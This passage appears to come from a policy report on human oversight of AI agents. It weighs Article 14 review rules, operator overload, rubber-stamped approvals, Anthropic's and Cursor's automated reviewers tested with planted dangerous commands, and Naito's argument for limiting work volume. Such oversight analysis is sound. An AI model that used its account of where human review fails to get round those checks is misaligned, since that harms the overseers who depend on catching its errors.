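Article 14 sets no limit on the number of agents or requests per person. Naito criticizes such rules because they set out what reviewers must do but not how staff can keep up with a growing volume of work. A company could give two operators excellent training and a stop button and still leave them responsible for 400 agents. A regulator could reply that two people can't oversee so many agents "effectively", or that they lack the necessary support. Results from tests with planted errors would help settle the dispute, though Article 14 does not require such tests.

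### Better support, fewer checks or slower deployment

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to take the needs of overseers as seriously as the abilities of agents. They argue that supervising agents weakens the skills it requires, because people who mostly approve work get less practice doing it. They propose breaks, rotation, planted errors, and having people record their own decision before they see the agent's. They would also avoid assigning approval to anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved.

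Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise in the middle of a changing plan. Passi and Singh add that it is unfair when operators who lack the time, training or authority to stop an agent become "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely.

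The companies that make coding agents want fewer human checks. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the coding company Cursor took this approach because people who see too many prompts stop reading them carefully, so asking more often can make an agent less safe. Anthropic says its auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. It has also argued, in a passage quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, that rules requiring approval of every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

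These companies also gain commercially from fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its team and enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Teams that adopted auto mode may already have been more productive. If auto mode did cause the increase, someone also has to review about 25% more changes, so part of the work may only have moved to review.

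For routine prompts, the case for fewer checks is still stronger, because Anthropic's automated reviewer caught more than six times as many of the planted dangerous commands as its testers did. Better support for people would have to close that gap, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test whether their proposals could. They also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less. The case for fewer checks is much weaker for the 40 requests an hour that software could not settle. Training, time and authority are likely to help people most with those requests.

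Naito argues for slowing the flow of work instead. If work grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays overload by only about 2.6 years. Cutting the growth rate to 15% would nearly double the time before work exceeded a fixed capacity. Work can also surge much faster. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting.

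Naito argues that if AI is used to check AI, a person who is accountable for the result still has to verify the checker. It is also not enough for AI to make mistakes less often than people do, because if the error rate halved while the volume of work tripled, the number of errors would rise by half.

In Naito's simulation, limiting the flow of work delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only expanding review. That figure depends on assumed growth rates, and most of the advantage disappears if people learn to get around the limits within about six years. Naito's argument is about institutions that anyone can send work to, such as courts, patent offices and scientific journals. A volunteer software project that receives code from strangers' agents is in a similar position, but a company with its own fleet can start fewer agents.

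Running fewer agents means losing the work the others would have done, so it is hard to justify while audits find no serious faults. It becomes the best choice when audits keep finding serious faults that both the software and the operators missed. More operators would not help much, because they would probably miss the same faults, while running fewer agents would limit the damage until someone worked out how to detect them.
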